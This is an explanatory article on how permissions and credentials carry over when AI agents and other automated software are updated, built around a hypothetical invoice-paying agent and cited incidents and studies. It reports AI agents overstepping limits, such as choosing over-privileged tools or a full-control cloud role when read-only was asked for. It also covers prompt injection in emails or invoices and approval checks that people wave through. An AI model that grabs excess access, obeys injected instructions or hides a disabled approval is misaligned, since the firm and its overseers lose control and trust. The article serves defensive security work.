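# Permissions, credentials and re-authorisation when automated software is updated

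## What an update replaces and where a program's authority comes from

Much software acts without a person at the keyboard. A phone app reads its owner's location in the background, a trading program sends orders to an exchange, and a company's AI agent (an AI model together with the software that lets it plan and use tools) answers mail or pays bills. Each can do so because a person or an organisation gave it the authority. Updates then change the software by replacing any part of the running system: its code, its AI model, its instructions or a tool it calls. The original authorisation usually stays in place, so the new version acts on a decision that somebody made about an earlier one. Vendors, regulators and users must decide whether the authority should pass to the new version unchanged, be reduced, or wait for re-authorisation, a fresh decision on whether the original one still holds.

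### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm buys an AI agent from a software vendor to handle supplier invoices. Every night the agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send their bills, compares each bill with the firm's purchase orders, and pays those that match. To pay, it uses a payment key, a long string of characters that the bank's payment service accepts as proof that a request comes from the firm. The finance manager tested version 1 on old invoices for a month, liked the results, and approved it to pay up to €500 at a time without asking. Larger payments wait until the manager clicks to approve them, and the payment service refuses any without that approval.

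One night in November, the vendor's automatic update installs version 2. By morning, version 2 has paid thirty-one invoices, and nobody at the firm has looked at it.

### What an update can reach

Several parties own pieces of this agent, and an update reaches some pieces more easily than others.

| Layer | In the invoice agent | Who normally controls it | Can an update touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
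| Code | The program that fetches mail, compares bills with orders and calls the payment service | The vendor | Yes; this is the ordinary case |
| AI model | The language model that reads each bill and picks the next step | The model's developer; the vendor or the firm picks the version | Yes, sometimes on the developer's own schedule |
| Instructions | The text that tells the model what counts as a valid bill and when to stop and ask | The vendor, with additions by the firm | Yes, by editing a file |
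| Tools | The connectors to the mailbox and the payment service | Whoever runs each connector, often a third company | Yes, even when the vendor changes nothing |
| Configuration | Which mailbox, which hours, which model version | The firm, starting from the vendor's defaults | Often, because new versions bring new defaults |
| Permissions | Read one mailbox; pay up to €500 at a time | The finance manager and the IT administrator | Not by itself, if another system enforces them; the new version can ask for more |
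| Credentials | The token that the agent shows to the mail system | The mail system issues it; the firm can withdraw it | It usually stays in place, and the new version goes on using it |
| Secrets | The payment key | The bank issues it; the firm stores it | It usually stays too, and new code can read whatever the old code could |

A permission is a rule, enforced by a system outside the program, that lets the program do a kind of action on a kind of resource. A credential is something a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a token or a certificate. A secret is data that gives access to whoever holds it. The payment key is both a secret and a credential, whereas a certificate is a credential that can be shared freely without harm.

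Whether an update can remove a rule depends on where the rule is kept. The €500 limit is a permission because the payment service applies it. If the firm had instead written "never pay more than €500 without asking" into the agent's instructions, the limit would have looked the same and worked on most nights, but the vendor could have deleted the sentence in a rewrite, or the model could have misread it. The distinction is less clear in real products. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard description of an agent's harness (the software around the model), including a list of which parts may change and which may not. In its hypothetical configuration of the coding agent Claude Code, the permission rules may change, subject to the authority of the user or a managed policy.

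For older software, a new version mostly means new code. An AI agent has more parts that can change. Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in, and holds that its behaviour depends on all four together. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, counts eight layers, including the text the model receives at each step, the scope of the credentials, and the conditions under which a proposed action is carried out. Liu also notes that an institution can change its agent's behaviour by editing a file, without retraining the model. The agent can therefore start acting differently while its code stays the same.

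The model an agent runs on can also change. Microsoft, which hosts AI models for other companies, offers a setting that automatically switches a deployed model to each new default version. It gives customers at least two weeks' notice and warns them that behaviour may change. Customers can opt out and keep the old version until it is retired, after which the deployment stops working.

Many agents also find and call outside tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Someone other than the agent's vendor may be able to replace any of these tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that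 a tool server can also give an agent new instructions while the agent is running. The same survey observes that instructions and stored memories are not part of any software package, so an ordinary inventory of packages and version numbers omits them.

### Asked for, granted and used

A program's authority starts with a grant, the recorded decision by which a person or organisation gives it a permission. The finance manager's approval is a grant. It sets up a delegation, in which the agent acts on the firm's behalf, and has a scope, the range of actions and resources it covers. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, distinguish authority from competence, which is what an agent can infer or plan, and from affordance, which is the set of actions its software lets it express. People easily confuse both with authority. A better model raises competence and a new tool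 adds affordance. Neither changes what the payment service allows, but both can change how much of what is allowed the agent uses.

A program may also get less access than it asks for. Web services commonly issue access tokens under the OAuth 2.0 standard. The program requests a scope, and the server that issues the token may ignore all or part of the request. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) requires the server to tell the program when the scope granted differs from the scope requested. The invoice agent's vendor asked for permission to read and send mail, but the firm's administrator granted only permission to read it.

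A program may also use less than its grant allows. The payment key permits payments to any bank account, but version 1 has only ever paid the firm's sixty registered suppliers, because its instructions tell it to look up each account in a list. Nothing in the grant stops version 2 from paying other accounts.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) collect figures on unused authority in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used 1% of their permissions. Another study found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 workflows, which are scripts that run automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub. The first figure comes from a company that sells software for managing permissions, and a permission that went unused during the analysis might still be needed at year end. The second counts the workflows with excess permissions but doesn't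 measure how large the excess was. Still, either figure would need a very large correction to be reassuring. The paper also describes a coding assistant that has to summarise one project's open issues. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of GitHub token gives it about forty, sixteen of which can write, in every project its user can reach.

The classic way to limit the damage from a bad update is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) asked that every program and every user operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, primarily to limit the damage from an accident or error. Companies mostly applied this only in part, giving out permissions by job role, because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains, nobody could set up a person's access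 afresh for every task. The same paper argues that software can work out an agent's permissions for each task, because the task arrives as text.

Least privilege reduces the damage version 2 can do, but it does not settle whether version 2 should have version 1's permissions. The minimum permissions each version needs may also differ. For example, if version 2 sends scanned bills to an outside service to have them read, it needs network access that version 1 could do without.

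### The check and the use

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone has to update that result whenever the authority changes. For AI agents, Surapani and colleagues prefer a check at each tool call to a single broad approval when the agent starts.

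The firm's payment service follows the principle, but version 2 still passes. On the night of the update, the service checks all thirty-one requests, finds a valid key and an amount of €500 or less each time, and pays. The checks compare each request with the grant, but they don't test whether the program making the request is the one the manager tried out. Whether version 2 counts as the same program depends on what the grant attaches to.

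Programmers have long known a smaller form of this problem, the gap between time of check and time of use. A program confirms that a user may write to a file, but an attacker swaps in a different file before the program opens it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the same gap between an agent's successive tool calls, using a definition from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger. They examined 66 tasks from an existing test suite, each with at least two calls, and judged by hand that in 56 of them a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. Such a gap gives an attacker an opening but doesn't show that an attack would succeed. In a simulated workplace chat system, the gap averaged 1.70 seconds, and merging the two calls into one operation cut it to 0.07 seconds.

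In the invoice agent's case, the manager's trial was the check, every payment is a use, and the gap lasts for months. Zhang and Zhang call the reuse of an old decision after such a change a "temporal relative" of the check-to-use gap. Here the agent or its circumstances change, rather than the file as in the classic case. Merging check and use would not help, because the manager would have to try out the agent again before each payment, which would save no work over paying the bills by hand. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model and have not measured how often old grants outlive a relevant change in real deployments.

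### The morning after

Version 2 could differ from version 1 in any layer, and who would notice depends on which.

- The vendor rewrote the code that compares bills with orders, and a slip now lets one order justify two bills. The vendor's tests may catch it. Otherwise the firm's bookkeeper finds a double payment at the end of the month.
- A newer model reads "1.200" on a German invoice as one euro twenty. The supplier notices first and complains, perhaps to the mailbox that only the agent reads.
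- While shortening the instructions, the vendor dropped the line about the list of registered accounts. Nobody notices until a fraudster sends a bill.
- The company that runs the payment connector made it repeat any request that gets no answer within five seconds. The bank's logs show the repeats, if anybody opens them.
- A new default in the configuration starts the agent every ten minutes instead of once a night. The administrator might spot the extra traffic.
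- Version 2 asks for permission to send mail. The mail system holds the request until the administrator decides.
- The token and the payment key stay the same, so neither the mail system nor the payment service registers that anything has happened.

Only the request to send mail is sure to reach a person at the firm before it takes effect. To catch the other changes early, the firm would need a record of version 1 to compare against. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a release baseline that can cover instructions, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as the program. Compiling one is laborious because an agent's authority is spread across instruction templates, tool registries, token scopes, memory settings and human approval steps (*AgentRiskBOM*, 2026). The agent should not write the record itself, because *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent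 Harness* warns that an agent able to switch off an approval could leave that change out of its own description.

### Software that runs unattended

An ordinary accounting program has authority to pay bills only while a clerk is using it. If an update garbles the amounts, the clerk sees €1.20 where €1,200 should be and stops. The invoice agent's permission stays in force all night, with no clerk watching. It limits the size of each payment but not the total, so two hundred wrong payments of €499 would cost the firm €99,800 without breaking any rule.

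The clerk also combines roles that are separated when an agent does the work. Surapani and colleagues observe that, with agents, one party may choose the action, another may ask for the task, separate software may hold the credentials, and a different service may receive the request. At the firm, the model chooses the action and the vendor's code holds the credentials while the manager is asleep. The update can replace both the model and the code, but the manager's judgement of the earlier versions stays in place.

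Strangers can write to the mailbox. Anthropic describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to process, and concedes that even several layers of defence give no guarantee. The agent's resistance to such an attack, hidden in an invoice for example, depends partly on the model's training and the instructions it was given, and a recent update may have changed both.

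It is easy to overrate human approval as a safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests it showed them. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness, but it hardly suggests close reading. Companies have run payment scripts unattended overnight for decades, but the owner of such a script could compare two versions and read what had changed. With a new AI model there are no lines of code to compare, and a version number cannot fully characterise how the model will behave, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

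## Should an update change only code?

One answer to the invoice firm's problem is a rule that an update may replace the program but must leave its authority alone. "Code" here has to include the AI model and its instructions, or the rule would forbid most updates to an agent. The rule comes in three strengths:

1. The freeze rule: an update never alters permissions, credentials or secrets.
2. The shrink-only rule: an update may take permissions away but never adds any.
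3. The ask-first rule: an update may add permissions, but only after someone approves the addition separately.

The shrink-only rule requires that P(new) ⊆ P(old), where P is the set of everything a program may do and each member pairs an operation with a resource, such as "read" with "the supplier mailbox". In other words, the old version must already have been allowed to do everything the new one may do. Lowering the payment limit from €500 to €300 passes, because the old limit already allowed payments up to €300. Swapping access to the mailbox for access to the calendar fails, although the agent has no more permissions than before. Zhang and Zhang call such a swap an incomparable change and put it under the same conditions as an expansion. The rule also counts what keys and tokens make possible. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to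 happen, directly or through a credential within its reach, so a new key that opens more accounts expands that authority even if no written permission has changed.

The shrink-only and ask-first rules differ in how they handle version 2's request to send mail. Under ask-first, the request arrives with the update and stays pending until the administrator decides. Under shrink-only, version 2 has to work without sending mail, and the vendor has to apply for the permission separately.

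"Separately" also rules out letting an agent's permissions follow whatever it claims to need. Zhang and Zhang object that the changed agent would then be helping to justify its own promotion. They want at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't produce with its existing authority, such as a verdict from an evaluator it doesn't control or a new signature from a person.

### The argument for the rule

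The argument for requiring a separate decision before an update adds powers has three premises: whoever made the grant approved a particular set of powers, the supplier gains from wider powers, and updates install while nobody is paying attention. If an update could add powers by itself, the supplier, which has the most to gain, could widen the grant without anyone reconsidering it.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also tested how carefully people read the prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or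 more prompts. The testers had no systems of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing such prompts with an automated check. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with careful judgement.

Setting rules in advance may not help people judge an agent's actions better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of eighteen actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action one by one. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules,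 which put the decision off until the agent acted, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

The invoice firm's manager was more careful than most of these people and watched version 1 handle old invoices for a month. But the manager never asked which bank accounts the payment key could reach, and so still did not judge a set of powers. The argument needs only the weaker premise that somebody accepted the old set of powers and has since lived with the results, whereas nobody has accepted the larger one. The same evidence does weaken the remedy, however, since a separate approval adds little if people give it without checking. The wording of the question seems to matter, since Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, against 3% of the individual permission requests.

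Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that promises private browsing, is a clear example supporting the second premise. The security company Koi reports that version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, began copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services to the publisher's servers. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy says that it discloses AI prompts for marketing analytics. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher, with over eight million users in total. Koi sells a product that detects such extensions, but others can easily check the release date and the privacy policy.

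Not every supplier is in the data business, and for many, wider powers mean more liability and harder questions from customers. But excess permissions can build up even when the supplier has no motive to seek them. *SkillScope* (2026) examined published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and found many over-privileged actions, mainly in the plain-language instructions. Agents also overreach on their own. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven AI agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. So the safer argument is that the supplier bears little of the harm from excess permissions, whether or not it profits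 from them.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the setting. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* notes that many users were therefore unaware of the change. Urban VPN Proxy did show a consent prompt mentioning AI chats, but only during setup, so people who had installed it before July 2025 never saw it. The premise fails for a company that tests each release before installing it. Such a company can make the decision when it reviews the update, provided that somebody checks the permissions as well as the features.

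Together, the repaired premises support the ask-first rule. The shrink-only rule also needs the premise that people can't decide freely about new powers when the request comes bundled with bug fixes they need. That is often true, though less so where suppliers must ship security fixes separately from new features, as an EU rule requires where technically feasible. The argument doesn't support the freeze rule's ban on removing permissions.

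### Objections

New features need new permissions. For example, an agent that will send payment reminders has to be able to send mail. Zhang and Zhang concede that a narrow, fixed grant will eventually stop a useful agent from finishing its work, or bring back the constant requests for confirmation that the grant was meant to avoid. This is a good objection to the freeze rule but a weaker one to the other two rules, because the vendor can ship the reminder feature switched off and the firm can turn it on by granting the permission. This delays the feature and gives somebody one more request to read.

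Another objection is that much modern software no longer separates code from permissions. Cloud developers often define their servers, network rules and permissions in the same files as the program and deploy them all together. "Change only code" then forbids nothing, because the permissions are code. The reply is to compare the resulting permissions with the old ones, whichever file they came from. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers tools that do this. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes an optional, paid check of whether P(new) ⊆ P(old), which compares an edited policy with the existing one and highlights any statement that grants new access. AWS's *class ConfirmPermissionsBroadening* documents a step that pauses a deployment if it would add permissions or firewall rules. AWS's developer blog explains that the step pauses only for additions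 so that a security engineer can review them without holding up other changes. AWS's deployment command can be set to ask for approval of any change, only of security-related changes, or never. These settings correspond only loosely to the three rules, and a team in a hurry can turn approval off.

The comparison has to be made between individual permissions, because comparing broader categories misses new permissions within a category, as happened with Android's permission groups. The comparison covers only what a policy file contains, so none of these tools would detect the removal of a limit written into the agent's instructions.

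A security fix may also have to revoke a key. If the payment key has leaked, the vendor's urgent update should be able to disable it, but the freeze rule would prevent this. Shrink-only allows it because revoking a key only removes authority. Replacing the key with one that grants exactly the same authority leaves P unchanged, though key rotation has its own difficulties.

Lastly, removing unused permissions, such as calendar access that version 2 no longer needs, should not require anyone's approval. The shrink-only and ask-first rules both allow this, as does Zhang and Zhang's model, which always permits contraction. Given these objections, the freeze rule has little to recommend it except simplicity.

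### Progent: narrowing without asking

If removing permissions needs no approval but adding them does, something has to tell the two apart reliably. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for AI agents. A Progent policy is a list of rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver (a program that settles questions of formal logic) checks whether the old policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. If so, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

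In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the chat service Slack, so the model that writes the policies proposes allowing three more tools. This expansion needs approval before it takes effect. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the next policy restricts Slack messages to that recipient. Because this change only narrows the policy, it takes effect at once. One of the emails the agent reads next contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if the instruction leads the model to propose adding the tool for sending email, that is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls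 can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such attacks. Most of that reduction came from starting with a narrow policy, which brought the rate down to 2.5% without any later changes. In the runs that reached 1.0%, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

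All of these are policy changes during a task, so the 6% doesn't measure how many software releases request more permissions. Shi and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the agent's model or basic instructions, but a vendor's update can alter both. The comparison still works after an update because it uses only the two policies, but it matters where the checking program runs. Progent can run as a library inside the agent or as a proxy between the agent and its tools. If the invoice agent's vendor ships the library as part of the agent, the next update can replace the check. The vendor's update can't replace a proxy that the firm runs itself, but the proxy can't check calls to built-in tools that bypass it.

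### Authority that was already there

Suppose the firm's mailbox holds 20,000 messages, of which 1,200 are in a folder called Invoices. The agent's token lets it read the whole mailbox, but version 1 opens only that folder. The vendor learns that some customers' bills end up outside the folder, so version 2 searches the whole mailbox. It now reads the manager's letters to a lawyer and passes them to the AI model along with the bills. The token and the permission have not changed. Version 2 satisfies all three rules, including the freeze rule.

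Let P be what a version may do and E what it actually does. The shrink-only rule, properly enforced, ensures that E(new) ⊆ P(new) ⊆ P(old), but not that E(new) ⊆ E(old), so a new version can still do things the old one was permitted to do but never did. Any later version could use the gap between P(old) and E(old), here 18,800 messages, from the day the administrator issued the token. If cloud accounts use only 1% of their permissions, as the vendor's figure cited earlier suggests, an update could increase the permissions a program uses a hundredfold without breaking the rule.

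Urban VPN probably worked this way. Koi reports that the extension detects visits to AI chat sites and inserts a script into the page, which intercepts everything the page sends and receives. The collection runs even when the VPN is off. Koi does not say whether version 5.5.0 asked for any new permission, but an extension that can already run scripts on those pages needs no further permission to read a chat.

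The rule does guarantee a fixed outer limit. Zhang and Zhang prove a version of this for agents that change while a grant is in force: however the agent changes, its effects stay within the ceiling that the user set. The proof requires that every action with a protected effect pass through an outside monitor, that the agent be unable to alter the monitor, and that any authority it hands on to other agents also stay under the ceiling. Each request must also cover everything the action will do. An update can break this last condition without changing any permission. For example, if a new version of the payment connector also sends a copy of each invoice to the connector's maker, the monitor receives only a request to pay and approves it. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not show that the new version is acceptable or does what the user wants.

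The guarantee is therefore weak if the original grant was broad. A token restricted to the Invoices folder would have stopped version 2 from reading anything else, and the vendor would have had to ask for wider access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* goes further and proposes issuing permissions for each task. Its reason is that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, which remains true however capable the agent becomes.

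Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for authority they hold above a small baseline. Each agent would have a budget and would pay for every minute it held an extra permission, whether or not it used it. As an illustration, they price reading at 1, writing at 3 and administration at 9. The price would also rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination, such as having private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world together. With one of these three, the price would be 1.5 times the base rate, and with two it would be 3 times. The system would refuse the third. An agent that kept access to the whole mailbox would use up its budget and automatically lose the extra access. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice.

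Tight grants also have a drawback. The closer P comes to what version 1 actually does, the more of version 2's new behaviour the rule will catch, and the more often an ordinary improvement will have to wait for approval. For Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant, a token limited to reading one project would have prevented a reported attack on private files, but the user's next task is to repair the code, which requires permission to write.

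### When the permissions change and the code does not

The firm can also change the permissions without changing the program. This may break a working task, even if the change only adds permissions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies permissions that run out with use, such as a right to send one message or delete one file. In its example, an agent has to delete file A and then file B. The first permission on its list is to delete B once, and the second is to delete A once. For each request, the system goes down the list and uses up the first permission that fits. Deleting A uses the second permission and deleting B uses the first, so the task succeeds.

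Now an administrator extends the first permission to cover either file. When the agent asks to delete A, the system uses up the first permission, because it now covers A. When the agent then asks to delete B, only the permission for A remains, so the system refuses. However, the agent could now delete A twice, which the old list did not allow.

A better way of matching requests to permissions would fix this task but not every task. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, each good for one use, and the agent asks for A. If the system uses up the first permission, a later request for B will fail. If it uses up the second, a later request for C will fail. The system has to choose before the later request arrives. Shivakumar and colleagues take this proof from earlier work on digital-rights licences.

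The example also shows a weakness in the subset test. Both before and after the revision, the only individual requests the agent can make are to delete A and to delete B. A checker that compares single requests would therefore find that P(new) equals P(old) and pass the revision as harmless. But the revision changed which sequences are allowed, removing A-then-B and adding A-then-A. For permissions with a quota, P has to contain whole sequences of actions. The invoice agent's €500 limit has the same weakness because it ignores the night's total.

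Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker that compares sequences and tested it on 51 revisions. It certified all 21 that kept every required task working and none of the 30 that broke one. They devised the revisions themselves, so the results don't measure how often real maintenance causes such failures. Only one change came from a real product, and it was benign. Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, raised its free quota from five messages to ten. The checker certified that change too, although the model leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its timed resets.

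Whether an update keeps required tasks working is separate from whether it is safe. When the researchers added a second permission to delete A, all six required tasks still worked, but the agent could also delete A twice. Removing the only permission for A allowed nothing forbidden, but left only one of the six tasks working. The shrink-only rule, which lets an update remove permissions without asking, can therefore stop required tasks. The checker did certify the removal of a permission that no sequence of requests could reach. An administrator who wants to clear out old permissions without stopping the nightly payments should use that test, which is stricter than checking whether a permission has gone unused for a few months.

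## Is the new version still the program that was approved?

A limit on new permissions assumes that version 2 is entitled to the old ones. No one is present during an update to decide whether a grant made for version 1 also covers version 2. The platform's designers decided this years earlier, when they chose the binding, which is what a grant attaches to.

Platforms commonly tie a program's permissions to its name, a hash of its exact code, its publisher's signing key, or a set of properties that a checker measures. After an update, the platform compares the chosen identifier or properties in the old and new versions. If they match, the new version keeps the permissions. Otherwise, it needs a new approval. A program can therefore keep its permissions despite an important change that the comparison misses, or lose them because of a harmless change that the comparison detects.

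### Names, hashes, keys and measurements

With name binding, the platform looks up the running program's name in a list and applies the permissions listed for that name. Browser extensions work much like this. The Chrome Web Store gives each extension a fixed ID, and when the account that controls the ID uploads a new version, browsers install it with the permissions that users gave the old one. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) describes an extension whose July 2026 version contained code for affiliate fraud (claiming sales commissions that the publisher hadn't earned). That version had the same ID as the working version before it, and the store still listed it in August.

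Software developers meet the same problem when they use someone else's GitHub Action, a ready-made step for automatic workflows. They can refer to the Action by a tag, such as 0.34.0, but its owner can move that tag to different code. On 19 March 2026 an attacker with stolen credentials moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the Action for Trivy, a security scanner, to code that collected passwords and keys. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), this lasted about twelve hours. The 77th tag was not moved because GitHub had locked it under a recently introduced feature. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* says the affected workflows looked normal because the malicious code ran first and then let the usual scan run.

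A developer can instead refer to the Action by its commit, an identifier that includes a hash of the code. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. The platform fetches only code that matches the commit, so projects that had pinned a recent safe commit kept getting the old code throughout the attack. Projects with pins from before 9 April 2025 were exposed for about four hours, because their pinned code, though safe itself, fetched a second Action by a tag that led to the attacker's version. A hash covers only the code it was computed from, not whatever that code later downloads. A grant tied to a hash also doesn't carry over to new releases, even a one-line security fix, so somebody has to approve each new version or stay on old code with known faults.

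Binding to the publisher's key is a compromise between these. The publisher signs every release with a private key, and the platform checks the signature against the key it recorded when the user first installed the program. Android lets a new version replace an installed app, and keep its data and permissions, only if the package name matches and the signature comes from the same key or from a newer key that the publisher has endorsed with the old one. A stranger can't ship an update under the app's name, and the publisher can fix bugs without asking anyone for approval. However, the platform will also accept a harmful update if the publisher signs it.

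Key binding can cancel a grant even when the program hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March a workflow with access to the certificate used to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. The company concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and announced that from 8 May macOS would block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with the old one. People with genuine, unmodified copies of ChatGPT therefore had to update them. Six weeks after the axios incident, malicious packages from TanStack, another JavaScript project, reached two employees' computers, and OpenAI replaced its certificates again, with a deadline of 12 June (*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, 2026).

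The remaining option is to list what must be true of the running system and measure it. For the invoice agent, the firm might require the same AI model, the same list of tools, and correct results on the old invoices from the manager's trial. A rewrite that preserves all three would keep the grant. Sealed storage, in which hardware releases a secret only to software with the expected measurements, applies the same idea to keys. This binding misses any change that nobody thought to measure, and with AI models it can also reject a program that hasn't changed. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested how closely nine models reproduced their own output when given the same input again. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. A strict comparison of outputs would repeatedly flag Kimi K2.5 as changed when it hadn't.

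| Binding | Version 2 inherits the grant if | It passes to something different when | A harmless change cancels it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name, ID or tag is the same | Someone takes over the name, or its owner puts different code behind it | The owner renames the program |
| Publisher's key | The signature matches the recorded key | A thief, a buyer or the publisher signs harmful code | The publisher replaces a key that may have leaked |
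| Exact hash | Every byte is the same | The code fetches other code or instructions as it runs | The vendor corrects a spelling mistake |
| Measured properties | The measurements match, within a set tolerance | The change affects something nobody measured | Results vary from one run to the next |

If the platform wrongly cancels a payment agent's grant, suppliers wait until morning for their money, but if it wrongly passes the grant on, the firm may pay a fraudster. The second error is much worse, which favours a strict binding, provided that the people who handle the extra approval requests read them.

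### Cursor's one-time approval

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, moved from a loose binding to a strict one in July 2025. A project opened in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, the outside tools the agent may use. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor then attached the approval to the name alone. If the command changed later, Cursor ran the new one without asking.

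The user had seen and approved a particular command, but the editor stored only its label. Teams often keep these files in a shared code repository, so a colleague, or anyone who had broken into a colleague's account, could change what ran on the user's computer. The Hacker News gives the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10.

Charikov and colleagues, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version, 1.3, on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the problem, so the researchers tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings the prompt back. In effect, the user now approves the exact text of the entry rather than its name. This fixes the flaw, but it also means users get prompts about spacing. Cursor could avoid many of these by ignoring differences in layout when it compares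 the command and its settings.

If Cursor's users approve the extra prompts as readily as users of Anthropic's coding agent approve theirs, they are likely to let a dangerous change through among the harmless ones. The stricter binding at least shows them the change.

It also covers only the configuration file. An entry may make Cursor start the latest release of a package, and the entry's text stays the same when the package changes. The text also stays the same if the entry gives the address of another company's server and that company changes the server's code or the tool descriptions it sends to the agent. In both cases, the approval still depends on a name, which is now part of the approved text.

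### When someone else controls the updates

Attaching a grant to a publisher works only while the people who earned the trust still control the releases and still deserve it. *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) describes how Cyberhaven, which sells software to stop firms' confidential data from leaking, lost control of its Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, an attacker phished an employee's credentials for the Chrome Web Store and used them to publish a malicious version. Its code was active from 01:32 UTC on 25 December. Cyberhaven's security team noticed at 23:54, about 22 hours later, and removed the package within an hour, but the code remained active until 02:50 on 26 December.

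The malicious version relied on permissions that data-protection software normally needs. It could copy cookies and logged-in sessions, and it mainly targeted accounts on social-media advertising and AI platforms. RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* estimates that automatic updates delivered it to about 400,000 users. Cyberhaven's code-signing keys were safe, but they didn't help because the store didn't let the company sign its extension, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025). An outside investigation linked the attack to a campaign that may have compromised more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total.

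The best-documented case of 2026 is the attack on the axios library, which disrupted OpenAI's signing. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's description of what happened. Over about two weeks, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company. They invited the maintainer to a convincing chat workspace and then to a video meeting, where the maintainer installed what looked like a missing component. This software gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer and, through it, the maintainer's account on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

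The attackers published a malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second one about 40 minutes later. The first outside detections came at around 01:00. When users posted warnings, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another contributor alerted npm at about 01:38, and npm removed both versions at 03:15, nearly three hours after the first had appeared.

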